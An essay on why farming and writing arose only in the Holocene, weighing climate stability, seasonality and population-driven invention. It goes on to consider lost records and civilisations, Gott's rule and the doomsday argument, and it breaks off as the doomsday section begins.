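Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that the climate made farming impossible during the last cold period of the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages before the Holocene.

Their argument begins with plant growth. Air in the last ice age contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Within this range, plants grow less when there is less carbon dioxide. They also need more water, because their leaves need more pores to take in the same amount of gas, and water escapes through the pores. Rainfall was also lower. One model of the coldest part of the ice age suggests that the land stored 33 percent less carbon than in the Holocene, and another suggests 60 percent less.

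The climate also changed abruptly. In the sea off central California, temperatures swung by about 8°C over centuries and millennia, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Greenland ice shows spikes of warmth and cold that lasted only a decade or two. Even today, bad weather destroys roughly 10 percent of a country's crops. Richerson and colleagues estimate that floods and droughts that now come once a century might then have come once a decade. Foragers could turn to another plant when one failed, but farmers who depended on a few crops would have starved.

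Finally, farming takes a long time to develop. A diet based on plants is often short of protein, and adopting one requires new tools, new divisions of work and new ways of sharing risk. Even in the Near East, where the change was fast, people took about 4,000 years to go from unspecialised foraging to village farming. In the ice age, the climate would have changed several times before people could finish the transition.

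The Natufians, foragers of the eastern Mediterranean, provide a partial test. They settled in villages and gathered wild cereals during a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago. When the cold returned for about a thousand years, during the Younger Dryas, they became mobile again. Carbon dioxide, which helps plants grow, kept rising throughout, so their return to mobility suggests that a cold or unstable climate could prevent farming despite that increase.

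Warmth alone was not enough to start farming. Feynman and Ruzmaikin, in *Climate Stability and the Origin of Agriculture*, count nine earlier sudden warmings in the last 40,000 years, none of which led to farming. They estimate that people needed about 2,000 years without large climate swings between centuries to develop it.

Richerson and colleagues add that farming was bound to spread once it became possible. Farmers can feed more people from the same land, so they tend to outnumber and displace neighbouring foragers. Farming spread slowly in some places. People in California and most of Australia were still foraging when Europeans arrived, after more than 10,000 years of favourable climate.

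### Storing food for the lean season

Parts of the tropics had been warm and inhabited for tens of thousands of years without any farming, which is a difficulty for the climate hypothesis. Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), proposes that the crucial change was a greater difference between seasons. By about 12,000 years ago, slow changes in the tilt of the Earth's axis and the shape of its orbit had made the contrast between summer and winter sunlight in the northern hemisphere stronger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Foragers in places with harsh winters or long dry seasons then had a reason to store food, which meant staying near it. Once settled, they could watch the same plants year after year and learn to grow them.

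Matranga explains the choice with a simple model. A band can spend July on a hill and December in a valley, or it can live on the hill all year and store food. The hill supplies 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley supplies nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December, so γ is the benefit of moving. Settlers spread their food evenly and eat 1 unit in each month. The model assumes that an extra unit matters more to people who have little, and measures wellbeing by the logarithm of what they eat. Settling is then better when

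(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1.

Suppose γ is 0.2. If σ is 0.4, nomads eat 1.4 units in July and 0.8 in December. The product of these two amounts is 1.12, so they should keep moving. If σ rises to 0.6, they eat 1.6 and 0.6, and the product falls to 0.96. They should then settle, even though settlers eat only 2 units in total and nomads eat 2.2. This could explain why people accepted a change that left them shorter on average than their foraging ancestors.

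Skeletons support this part of the theory. When children start growing again after a period of hunger, their bones may keep thin marks called Harris lines. Nomadic foragers in the central Ohio Valley averaged 165 centimetres in height and 11 Harris lines each. After people there took up farming, they were about 3 centimetres shorter but averaged only four lines. They apparently ate less but went hungry less often.

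To test the theory globally, Matranga compared the dates when people began to farm with a simulation of the world's climate over the past 22,000 years, divided into large grid squares and 500-year periods. In the preferred estimate, an extra 8°C difference between summer and winter temperatures is associated with farming starting about 1,500 years earlier. The paper's introduction gives a more cautious figure of 1,000 years.

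The effect on invention appears larger. In a square with the average temperature difference between seasons, 12°C, the chance that people would invent farming in any given 500 years was about 1 in 2,600. Where the difference was 8°C larger, the chance was about 1 in 700.

These estimates rest on only seven inventions. The dates of adoption often apply to whole countries, and when Matranga compares only places within the same neighbourhood, temperature no longer has an effect but seasonal rainfall does. The archaeological evidence is also mixed. In Mexico, people began to cultivate plants before they settled down or stored much food, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Seasonality probably encouraged farming, but its exact effect is uncertain.

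The two climate theories are compatible. Stored grain can get people through a predictable yearly winter, but it would rot or run out during an unpredictable run of ten bad years. Storing food was therefore most worthwhile in the early Holocene, when the seasons were strong but the climate was fairly stable from one century to the next.

### The last warm period

Neither theory easily explains why archaeologists have found no trace of farming from the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed. The air contained more carbon dioxide than in the early Holocene, so a lack of it was not the obstacle. Weak seasonality was not the obstacle either, because the Earth's orbit was more elongated then, which made the contrast between northern summers and winters even stronger.

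An unstable climate might have been the obstacle, but the evidence conflicts. Antarctic ice shows a short peak of warmth instead of a long plateau, and some northern records suggest a variable climate. Others show stable conditions from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago. If those records are accurate, the stable period was five times as long as Feynman and Ruzmaikin think farming requires.

Richerson and colleagues wrote in 2001 that people of that time were "uniformly archaic in behavior" and very likely incapable of developing agriculture. The engravings from about 100,000 years ago make such a sharp divide between them and later people harder to defend. They may instead have been intelligent enough to farm but lacked the tools and knowledge that their descendants accumulated over the next 100,000 years. Under either explanation, a good climate was not enough to produce agriculture.

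### Could the timing be a coincidence?

Matranga counts seven populations that independently invented farming, in the Fertile Crescent of the Near East, north China, south China, sub-Saharan Africa, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America. All seven did so within the last 12,000 years. If each invention had been equally likely to happen at any time in the past 300,000 years, each would have had a 4 percent chance of falling in this period. The chance of all seven falling in it would be 0.04⁷, or about 1 in 6 billion.

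People may have been capable of farming for only the last 50,000 years. The chance for each invention would then be 24 percent, and the chance for all seven would be 0.24⁷, or about 1 in 20,000.

Part of this apparent coincidence may be an observation selection effect. Only farming has supported societies with people who calculate such odds, so those people may always find that farming began fairly recently. A fairer test ignores how long ago the inventions happened and asks how often all seven would fall within 12,000 years of one another. If that window covers a fraction w of the whole period, the probability for n random dates is

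n × wⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1) × wⁿ.

For seven inventions, this gives about 1 in 36 million over 300,000 years and 1 in 940 over 50,000 years.

The calculation also assumes that the inventions were independent. The crops differed from region to region, and Richerson and colleagues found no sign that the early farmers had farming neighbours. This is good evidence that seeds did not spread between regions, but it is harder to rule out that the idea of farming did. If only four of the inventions were truly independent, the last figure would change from 1 in 940 to about 1 in 22. Feynman and Ruzmaikin discuss four regions, so they are too confident when they call it "certain" that chance was not responsible.

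With seven independent inventions, the chance of inventing farming is very unlikely to have stayed constant. The calculation does not show why it rose. A sudden improvement in the climate would have raised it everywhere at once, but gradual growth in population and knowledge might have done so too.

### More people, more ideas

Economists' standard explanation for why progress was so slow for most of our past is that few people were alive to invent things. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Population quickly grows to the largest number that existing technology can feed, so new inventions lead to a larger population, which then invents more.

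Together these assumptions imply that the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size. If the population is p and k is a constant, it grows each year by the fraction k × p. Ordinary exponential growth has a fixed rate, so each doubling takes equally long. Here the rate itself rises, and after t years a population that started at p has become

1 / (1/p − kt).

The population has doubled when t = 1/(2kp). The next doubling starts from 2p, so it takes half as long, and the one after that takes a quarter as long. The first doubling therefore takes as long as all the later ones put together. Such a population grows very little for a very long time, and almost all of its growth comes in a short period after that, although the same rule applies throughout.

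Kremer tested the rule on estimates of the world's population going back a million years. The annual growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people. By that rule, a population of 1 million would take about 95,000 years to double, and a population of 1 billion about 95 years. Growth from 1 million to 4 million would take 143,000 years, but in Kremer's table it took 290,000, from 300,000 to 10,000 BCE. The prediction is off by a factor of two, which is not bad for such a simple rule, especially since the early population figures are little better than guesses. The rule stopped working in the late twentieth century, as people got richer and had fewer children.

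Population and technology could also have grown together for some other reason. To test this, Kremer compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have had the most advanced technology by about 1500, just after European ships restored contact.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in about 1500 | Technology |
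|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Foraging, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | Foraging, without those tools |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | Inhabitants had died out |

The order matches the prediction. If land area made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance only once in 24 times, and all five regions only once in 120. The Tasmanians had even lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. A small population may have too few skilled people to pass on everything it knows.

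Still, the test has only five cases, and large regions have other advantages, such as more wild species suitable for farming. Kremer's formula also predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. The test supports the claim that population size matters but cannot show how much.

An older theory held that people slowly filled the world until hunger forced them to farm. Richerson and colleagues showed that populations grow too fast for this to explain the long delay before farming. If a population starts at 1 percent of what the land can support and grows by up to 1 percent a year, it reaches 99 percent in about 920 years. Hunger would therefore have been common throughout the ice age. Kremer's model avoids this problem because it attributes the delay to slow invention rather than slow reproduction.

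The most likely explanation for the timing combines population and climate, since neither is enough alone. According to Kremer's figures, the population grew by only a fifth between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE, from 3.3 to 4 million, which is too gradual to account for a sudden series of inventions. Climate explains the suddenness, but it doesn't explain why people weren't farming 125,000 years ago, when the climate was also suitable. In the combined account, people in that earlier warm period hadn't yet accumulated enough knowledge. By the time they had, the climate was too unstable, and they had to wait until the Holocene.

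### From stored grain to written accounts

Most farming peoples never invented writing, so farming alone does not explain why writing began. One theory is that grain played a special role because it is easy to tax. Families can leave roots such as cassava in the ground until they need them, and the roots rot soon after they are dug up. Cereals ripen above ground at a predictable time, and farmers have to harvest them quickly and store them. *The Origin of the State* points out that a tax collector could seize part of such a store even from a village that grew no more than it needed. On this theory, rulers could live on taxes wherever people grew grain, and they needed records of who had paid.

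Opie and Atkinson (2025) tested this sequence on 868 societies in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*. Related societies often inherit the same customs, so treating them as separate cases would exaggerate the evidence. Opie and Atkinson therefore placed the societies on a family tree of the world's languages. For each pair of traits, such as grain and statehood, they estimated how readily societies gained one trait with and without the other. They defined a state as a society with at least three levels of authority above the local community.

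States hardly ever arose in their model unless grain was already the main crop. Irrigation and other intensive methods were more often a result of states than a cause, which counts against the older view that states arose because farmers produced a large surplus. But fourteen of the 90 states with known crops relied mainly on something other than grain, usually roots. Most of these were in tropical Africa, and among the societies of the Atlantic-Congo language family there was no link between grain and states.

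The evidence about taxes covers only 83 societies. Writing existed in 12 of the 30 that levied regular taxes and in 5 of the 53 that did not. The model suggests that taxation came first, that writing and states each made the other more likely, and that states rarely lost writing once they had it. The link between grain and taxation is weaker, and it nearly vanished in one of Opie and Atkinson's checks.

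This evidence is also limited because nearly all the literate societies in such samples learned writing from other societies. The study therefore mainly shows which societies adopt writing, and the few places that invented it need separate study.

The fullest evidence comes from Mesopotamia. From about 8000 BCE, people in the Near East used small clay tokens, which the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat interpreted as counters for goods. In the fourth millennium BCE, officials enclosed tokens in hollow clay balls, sometimes pressing them into the outside first so that others could check the contents without breaking the ball. These marks made the tokens inside unnecessary, and a flat piece of clay could replace the ball. Schmandt-Besserat's claim that many later signs took their shapes from tokens is more controversial.

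Seals were another source. Officials rolled carved cylinders over wet clay to show who was responsible for a container or a storeroom. Kelley and colleagues matched signs in the later script to seal images connected with the transport of jars and cloth.

The earliest tablets recorded little except quantities. Of the 47 signs in use between 3500 and 3350 BCE, 39 were numerals. Between 3200 and 3000 BCE there were 838 signs, and 733 of them stood for things or ideas, such as sheep or grain. Bentz and Dutkiewicz attribute this growth to an expanding economy with more kinds of goods to record. Scribes simplified the pictures through constant use, until the signs no longer looked much like what they stood for. It was then easier to use them for sounds, much as an English speaker could write "belief" with a bee and a leaf.

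The tablets represented spoken Sumerian in this way only by about 2500 BCE, so by the strict definition, the first 800 years of recorded history contain no full writing. Historians include those years because the later script helps them understand many of the earlier signs. No known later script developed from the cave signs to help interpret them.

According to Bentz and Dutkiewicz, people invented full writing independently at least three or four times, and possibly once more in the eastern Pacific. China and Mesoamerica, the region of the Maya and their neighbours, are clear cases because they had no known contact with older scripts. Whether Egypt invented writing independently is debated. Its earliest inscriptions, including small labels from a royal tomb at Abydos, are about as old as the first script of Uruk. The signs of the two scripts look quite different, but Egyptians were already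 in contact with Mesopotamia and could have borrowed the idea of writing without the signs.

Taxation explains the origin of writing better in Mesopotamia than elsewhere. The oldest substantial body of Chinese writing, from about 1200 BCE, consists of questions to ancestors and gods, which diviners carved on bones and turtle shells. Early inscriptions in Mesoamerica mostly record calendar dates and people's names. Scribes in both regions may have kept accounts on materials that have since rotted. On the surviving evidence, however, rulers wanted writing for ritual and prestige as well as revenue.

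A large state evidently needs records, but they do not have to be written. In the early sixteenth century the Inca empire governed perhaps 10 million people without writing as it is usually understood. Its officials recorded censuses and tribute on knotted cords called khipus, where the type and position of a knot showed a number. Scholars can read many of the numbers but still disagree about whether some cords also recorded names or stories. The empire is a strong counterexample to the view of the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, whom Scott quotes in *Against the Grain*, that writing "appears to be necessary" for a centralised state to sustain itself.

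In three regions where farming did lead to writing, the delay was about 6,000 to 7,000 years. In the Near East it was about 6,000 years. In China, people grew domesticated rice by 10,000 to 9,000 years ago and left their first substantial texts about 3,200 years ago. In Mesoamerica, they domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago and began to write between about 900 and 300 BCE. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that societies large enough to need written records developed slowly everywhere. If people had begun farming 125,000 years ago, they might therefore have had just enough time to develop writing before the warm period ended.

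## Could earlier records or civilisations have been lost?

These delays depend on the oldest surviving documents, which may not be the oldest ever written. If earlier ones rotted or burned, recorded history looks short partly because its beginning is missing. Greek and Roman writers were arguing about this more than 2,000 years ago, when the earliest inventors and wars they had heard of dated from about a thousand years before their own time.

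### Lucretius's argument

In the first century BCE, the Roman poet Lucretius argued in *De Rerum Natura* (1916 translation) that the world had a beginning and was still new. If the earth and sky had always existed, he asked, why had no poet sung of anything before the legendary wars at Thebes and Troy, and why had the deeds of earlier heroes been forgotten? He added that the arts were still improving. Shipbuilders kept adding new equipment, musicians had recently invented new sounds, and Lucretius himself was the first to explain his school's account of nature in Latin.

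The argument has four premises (1, 2, 3 and 5) and two conclusions:

1. If people had always existed, they would have started composing histories and perfecting their arts an unlimited time ago.
2. At least some of the results would have survived.
3. The oldest histories go back only to Thebes and Troy, and the arts are still improving.
4. So people have not existed for long.
5. The world is not much older than its people.
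6. So the world is young.

Modern dating refutes premise 5. Lucretius was right that the Earth had a beginning, but wrong that it was recent. The Earth existed for about 4.54 billion years before *Homo sapiens*, so we can infer almost nothing about its age from the age of our species.

*De Aeternitate Mundi*, written by the Jewish philosopher Philo in Alexandria in the first century CE, preserves an argument for this premise. Philo took the argument from Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor, who was trying to refute it. Its supporters held that the arts must be exactly as old as humanity, because people are rational by nature and could not live without the arts. They added that if humans had a beginning, so did the other animals, and so did the earth, water and air in which animals live. The last step is weak, because earth, water and air could have existed before any animals lived in them.

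### Fires, floods and forgetting

Ancient critics mostly attacked premise 2. In Plato's *Timaeus* (1929 translation), an Egyptian priest tells the Athenian statesman Solon that the Greeks are like children because they have no old traditions. He says that fire and water have destroyed most of mankind many times. Fires kill the people in the mountains. Floods sweep the cities into the sea and spare only the herdsmen, who cannot write, so nobody leaves a record for many generations. According to the priest, the Nile saves Egypt from the fires by rising, and Egypt escapes the floods because its water wells up from below instead of pouring down on the fields. Its temples therefore hold records going back 8,000 years.

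Plato's *Laws* (1926 translation) explains why recovery from a flood would be slow. The flood fills the mines, the survivors' few tools wear out, and they cannot make new ones until somebody rediscovers metalworking. Plato's speaker also argues that people must have lost their earlier discoveries, because otherwise nothing would have been left to invent in recent times. Three centuries later, Lucretius would draw the opposite conclusion from recent inventions.

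Aristotle's *Meteorology* describes less dramatic losses. In a long famine people leave a few at a time, and by the time the last ones go, nobody remembers the first departures. He thought great floods happened, but only in one region at a time. Chroust's *Aristotle, Metaphysics 981 b 13-25* collects the passages in which Aristotle claims that people have developed the arts and sciences to their limit many times and lost them again. Groisard's *Catastrophe and cyclical time in Ancient thought* explains that, for Aristotle, humanity could still be eternal because people could always move to a region that was still habitable.

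Regional disasters can explain why one people forgets its past, but they don't explain well why no people anywhere has documents from 10,000 years ago. Some regions should have escaped, as Egypt does in Plato's story.

Lucretius replied to the critics that if disasters have wiped out whole peoples, a somewhat worse one could destroy the earth and sky too, just as we know we are mortal because we catch the diseases that killed others. Nothing so vulnerable could have lasted through an infinite past. In modern terms, if every age brings the same small chance p of total destruction, the chance of surviving n ages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. This is a reasonable answer to someone who believes in an eternal world. But in giving it, Lucretius concedes that disasters may have destroyed earlier records, so the lack of poems about earlier events no longer shows that people are recent.

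The critics were right that whole societies can forget their past. Bronze Age Greeks kept accounts on clay tablets in a script now called Linear B. After their palaces fell in about 1200 BCE, the Greeks left no surviving writing for some 400 years, and then adopted a different script. In Lucretius's time, Mesopotamian records already went back more than 3,000 years, and a few Babylonian scholars could still read them. Lucretius shows no knowledge of these records, and he mistook the earliest events in Greek and Roman tradition for the beginning of history.

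However, these records survived after people forgot them. The fires that destroyed the Greek palaces baked many of the tablets hard, and archaeologists dug them up 3,000 years later.

### Hume's cherry trees

David Hume returned to the argument in part 6 of his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). The character Cleanthes grants that the late origin of the arts is some evidence against an eternal world, but calls the argument "a little precarious". Ancient learning nearly perished after the barbarian invasions of Europe, and he thinks that if the upheavals had lasted a little longer, Europeans would have known nothing about the world of a few centuries before.

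Cleanthes proposes better evidence, the plants and animals that people carry with them. The Roman general Lucullus was the first to bring cherry trees from Asia to Europe, where they now grow wild in the woods. Vines had been in France for less than 2,000 years, and cows, sheep and pigs in America for less than 300. If people had existed for ever, somebody would have moved these species long before, and the species would have survived in their new homes even when empires fell. Philo, another character, answers that the sea once covered every part of the globe, so a large enough convulsion could have removed the trees as well.

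This argument fails to show that the world is young, for the same reason as Lucretius's, but it works better as a test for lost human societies. The cherry is a poor example because wild cherries grew in Europe long before Lucullus, but the American example is sound. Cattle that escaped from Spanish settlers soon formed wild herds, so if an earlier society had regularly shipped livestock across the Atlantic, Columbus's successors would probably have found the descendants of its animals.

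### The Silurian hypothesis

In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018), a climate scientist and an astrophysicist, ask whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation built by another species millions of years before humans. They named the idea after intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. They define an industrial civilisation as one that harnesses outside sources of energy on a global scale, as humans have done for about 300 years, and they consider the period from 400 million to 4 million years ago.

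If a civilisation had existed many millions of years ago, its ruins would probably not be found. The oldest large area of land surface still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. The sea floor holds no sediment older than about 170 million years, because the crust beneath it sinks back into the Earth. Cities cover less than 1 percent of the planet today, and geologists can examine only a tiny fraction of any ancient surface.

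Fossils are also rare. Palaeontologists have found only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaurs, or a handful for every 100,000 years that dinosaurs existed. A species that had existed for as short a time as ours might have left no known fossils. Schmidt and Frank conclude that we are unlikely to find objects or bones from a civilisation that existed more than about 4 million years ago.

Chemical traces spread more widely. Mud on the deep-sea floor builds up by a few centimetres per thousand years at most, so the layer formed during three centuries of industry would be about one centimetre thick. Burning fossil fuels lowers the share of carbon-13 in the air and the sea, because the fuels come from living things, which contain relatively little of it. Fertilisers change the balance of nitrogen isotopes, and mining and manufacturing release metals.

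Natural events can leave a very similar layer. The closest match is the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a sudden warming 56 million years ago that may have begun when magma heated sediments rich in organic matter.

| Change | Industrial era, up to 2018 | Warming of 56 million years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Main release of carbon | About 300 years | Perhaps less than 5,000 years |
| Carbon-13 relative to carbon-12 | Down by about 1 part in 1,000 | Down by more than 3 parts in 1,000 |
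| Temperature | Up by about 1°C | Up by 5–7°C |
| Metals in sediment | More lead, chromium, gold and others | More chromium, zinc, vanadium and molybdenum |
| Animals | Rats, mice and cats spread; other species die out | Mammals and lizards spread in North America; 30–50 percent of one group of seabed organisms die out |

The industrial changes are faster, but geologists could hardly use speed to identify them in such old sediment. Burrowing animals mix the mud, and dating methods are rarely precise enough to distinguish a change that took three centuries from one that took several thousand years.

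Some traces would be unmistakable. Plastics buried in the seabed may last a very long time. Plutonium-244, which a large nuclear war would scatter, has a half-life of about 81 million years and no known natural source except exploding stars. About 62 percent of it would remain after 56 million years. But another species might never have made plastics or nuclear weapons. A release of fossil carbon is a more likely trace, because every industrial society needs energy, but natural processes release it too. A civilisation that lasted much longer than ours would not necessarily be easier to find, because it would probably have had to learn to pollute less.

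Schmidt and Frank "strongly doubt" that any such civilisation existed. They warn that an imagined civilisation could explain almost any odd layer of rock, so the lack of another explanation is not evidence for one. They recommend finding out how long industrial chemicals last in ocean sediment, then re-examining the layers from known abrupt events. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology, also suggests looking for the remains of large mines.

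The lack of plausible ancestors is a better reason to doubt that an earlier industrial society existed than the lack of ruins. If a brief industrial society 100 million years ago would have left nothing that we would have found, then finding nothing is almost no evidence against it (the Bayes factor is close to 1). One short-lived species could easily be missing from the fossil record, but it would have had relatives over millions of years, and no known land animal from that period had a brain as large as ours relative to its body. A confirmed case would matter a great deal to the debate about hard steps, because it would show that the last step had happened twice on one planet.

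### Why a lost human civilisation is less likely

Schmidt and Frank's limit of 4 million years is more than ten times the age of our species. Caves, lake beds, old land surfaces and ice survive from the last 300,000 years, and archaeologists have found stone tools and hearths from throughout the period. The lack of any trace of industry is therefore much stronger evidence against a lost industrial civilisation in this period than in the more distant past.

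Bubbles in Antarctic ice contain air from the last 800,000 years. Carbon dioxide stayed between about 170 and 300 parts per million until the industrial era and has now passed 420. If an earlier society had burned coal and oil as we have, some of the extra gas would have stayed in the air for thousands of years, long enough for the bubbles to capture it.

Smelting leaves traces on a much smaller scale. *A Roman provincial city and its contamination legacy* notes that pollution from Roman mines and smelters appears in Arctic and Alpine ice and in European peat bogs. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* explains that lead usually occurs in the same ore as silver, so lead pollution shows roughly when and how much people were smelting. In *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution*, a synthesis of such records, the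 rises and falls in lead follow the history of mining that archaeologists had already worked out. A forgotten society that smelted on a Roman scale should have left a peak in lead that no known mines could explain. The method would miss a few village coppersmiths, since lead levels stayed low even in the Bronze Age.

An industrial society would also have used up the best ores. Early metalworkers found lumps of pure copper and rich ores at the surface, and early coal miners dug into seams exposed on hillsides. Most such deposits take millions of years to form, so new ones could not have formed within the lifetime of our species.

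Farming is harder to rule out because it needs no metal or coal, but it changes the species that people farm. Gillis and colleagues describe how two wild grasses in northern China were evolving into broomcorn and foxtail millet by 6,500 years ago, around the time people settled in villages. *Genomic, Transcriptomic and Epigenomic Tools* explains that geneticists can use genomes to estimate when, where and how many times people domesticated a species.

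The known dates for domestication are all recent compared with the age of the Earth. Wolves were domesticated first, at least 15,000 years ago, according to *Unlocking the origins and biology of domestic animals*. *Future-Proofing Agriculture* dates domesticated figs in the Jordan Valley to about 11,300 years ago and squash in Mexico to about 10,000 years ago.

Pollen is less reliable evidence. *Continuous presence of proto-cereals in Anatolia since 2.3 Ma* reports cereal-like pollen in lake sediments more than 2 million years old. Grazing animals may have influenced the evolution of the grasses that produced it, so such pollen does not prove that anyone was farming.

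Evidence from living species cannot rule out a small farming society in the distant past. Many crops can no longer scatter their own seeds and would have died out with their farmers. Livestock can survive without people, and the wild sheep of Corsica and Sardinia descend from flocks that early farmers brought there. A farming society that spread across a continent would probably have left wild descendants of its livestock, as well as seeds, bones and soil washed from its fields. But a few villages in one valley 125,000 years ago could have vanished completely.

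### Wood, skin and drowned coasts

Most of what people made has rotted. Wood lasts only where it stays waterlogged, frozen or very dry. Wet ground at Kalambo Falls in Zambia preserved two logs that someone shaped and fitted together about 476,000 years ago, before our species existed, and almost nothing like them survives from the next several hundred thousand years. Preserved skin is even rarer. The oldest known tattoos on preserved skin belong to a man who froze in the Alps about 5,300 years ago, when scribes in Uruk were making their first tablets. People almost certainly marked their skin long before that.

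Early *Homo sapiens* may therefore have made many more signs than we know of. The lost signs were probably similar to those that survive on bone and ivory, which did not develop into writing over some 10,000 years.

Other evidence lies under the sea. Philo lists three Greek cities that were said to have sunk beneath it. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, sea level was some 120 metres lower, and the water has since covered an area larger than Europe. Divers have explored one farming village, Atlit Yam, built about 9,000 years ago and now off the coast of Israel. Older settlements may lie further out, including some larger than any we know from the ice age.

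A literate civilisation is much less likely to lie undiscovered on land now under the sea. To leave no trace on today's dry land, its farmers would have had to stay on the coastal plains and never follow the rivers inland, and its traders would have had to carry nothing durable to people on higher ground. Where the coast is steep, the shoreline moved only a short distance, and nearby caves contain shells and stone tools left by foragers.

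### How much of the record is missing?

Lost documents probably would not extend Mesopotamia's written record much further back. If scribes there had written on wood or leather for many centuries before using clay, their first clay tablets should show a mature script, but the script on those tablets was still developing.

In China, by contrast, the oldest substantial texts already use a developed script with thousands of characters, one of which seems to depict a document made of strips tied together. People there had probably been writing on bamboo or wood for some time by then, perhaps for centuries. Something similar may be true of Mesoamerica.

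Even a much larger loss would barely change the proportions. If people somewhere had written on bark for 5,000 years before the first tablets, writing would be 10,300 years old. That would be 3.4 percent of the existence of *Homo sapiens* instead of 1.8 percent, and one part in 440,000 of the age of the Earth. For lost writing to fill even half of the gap between the first humans and the first tablets, people would have had to write for nearly 150,000 years without leaving one recognisable text on stone, bone, shell or clay.

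## Does a short past tell us how long humanity will last?

Writing is young even if we allow for lost documents, and so is our species. The simplest way to estimate how long either will last uses only its age.

### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed such a method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumed that we are not observing things at a special time. If something lasts T years in all, the present is then equally likely to be any moment in those T years, and there is a 95 percent chance that it falls neither in the first fortieth nor in the last. If exactly one fortieth has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past. If only one fortieth remains, the future is 1/39 as long. With 95 percent confidence, then,

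past / 39 < future < 39 × past.

More generally, the chance that the future will be at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y), so anything has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Gott assumed that *Homo sapiens* was 200,000 years old and estimated that it would last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more. The table uses newer dates and also applies the rule to births.

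| What we count | So far | 95 percent range for the future |
|---|---|---|
| Years of writing | 5,300 | 140 to 207,000 |
| Years of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 7,700 to 11.7 million |
| Births since writing began | 100 billion | 2.6 billion to 3.9 trillion |
| All human births | 117 billion | 3 billion to 4.6 trillion |

Under the two forecasts in years, writing has an even chance of ending within 5,300 years, but humans have less than a 2 percent chance of dying out by then. There would therefore be a 48 percent chance that people will still exist in 5,300 years but no longer write. Nothing we know about writing supports this figure, which arises only because writing is younger than the species.

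Counting births and counting years give conflicting forecasts of human extinction. At roughly 135 million births a year, close to today's rate, 4.6 trillion births would take about 34,000 years. The chance that humans will last longer than that is 2.5 percent if we count births and 90 percent if we count years. The forecasts differ because most births are recent, so a random birth is likely to fall later in human history than a random year. "Not special" therefore has no definite meaning until we choose what to count. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the book *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for counting births, since most people so far have lived late in the history of the species. Counting births also gives nearly the same forecast for how long writing will last as for how long the species will.

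The rule has done well in tests. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott describes listing the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his first paper appeared. Forty had since closed, all within the predicted range. Of the 313 world leaders in office that day, 295 left office within the predicted range, 17 did not, and one case was still undecided.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves explains why these successes prove little. If we choose a large group of things without regard to age, about half of them will be in the first half of their existence, whatever their usual lifespan. The rule is therefore right on average for the group, but it can be badly wrong for a member whose age we know. For example, a man of 60 does not have an even chance of reaching 120. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and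 offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten. Caves would bet that the dog would die before reaching twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By the rule, Gott could expect to win $3,000 in total. Gott declined, replying that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. By 2008 all six had died without reaching twice their 1999 ages.

Learning a thing's age rules out the lifespans it has already exceeded but doesn't change the relative chances we gave the others beforehand. Caves shows that this reproduces Gott's rule in one case, when the prior chance of lasting longer than T years is proportional to 1/T. The chance that something of age t will reach (1 + Y) × t is then 1/(1 + Y). Things with this distribution have no typical lifespan. According to Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Broadway shows come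 close to this distribution once they have run for a few months, which helps to explain why the rule did so well on them. It did worse on shows that had run for only a few days, giving them a 97.5 percent chance of closing within 156 days when only 78 percent did.

Gott answers that he uses such a prior because he does not know the relevant timescale, not because he thinks there is none. Nobody has data on how long intelligent species last. The philosophers Monton and Kierland, who defend Gott, imagine an astronaut on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. The astronaut should expect a geyser that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago.

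That seems right for the geysers, about which the astronaut knows nothing else, but we know more about humanity. Mammal species last about 2 million years on average, and people have recently learned how to destroy themselves. Olum thinks a sensible forecast would have two peaks, one for extinction or collapse fairly soon and the other for spreading through the galaxy and surviving for a very long time. We can learn almost nothing about which is more likely from the age of the species. Caves recommends the rule only for things with no identifiable timescale, which excludes humanity.

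### The doomsday argument

Brandon Carter, who devised the hard-steps model, and the philosopher John Leslie developed an argument that is based on numbers of people and takes into account what we already believe about the future. It relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, the rule that a person should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers in their *reference class*. The reference class is the group of observers the person regards as comparable with themselves, such as all humans who will ever live.

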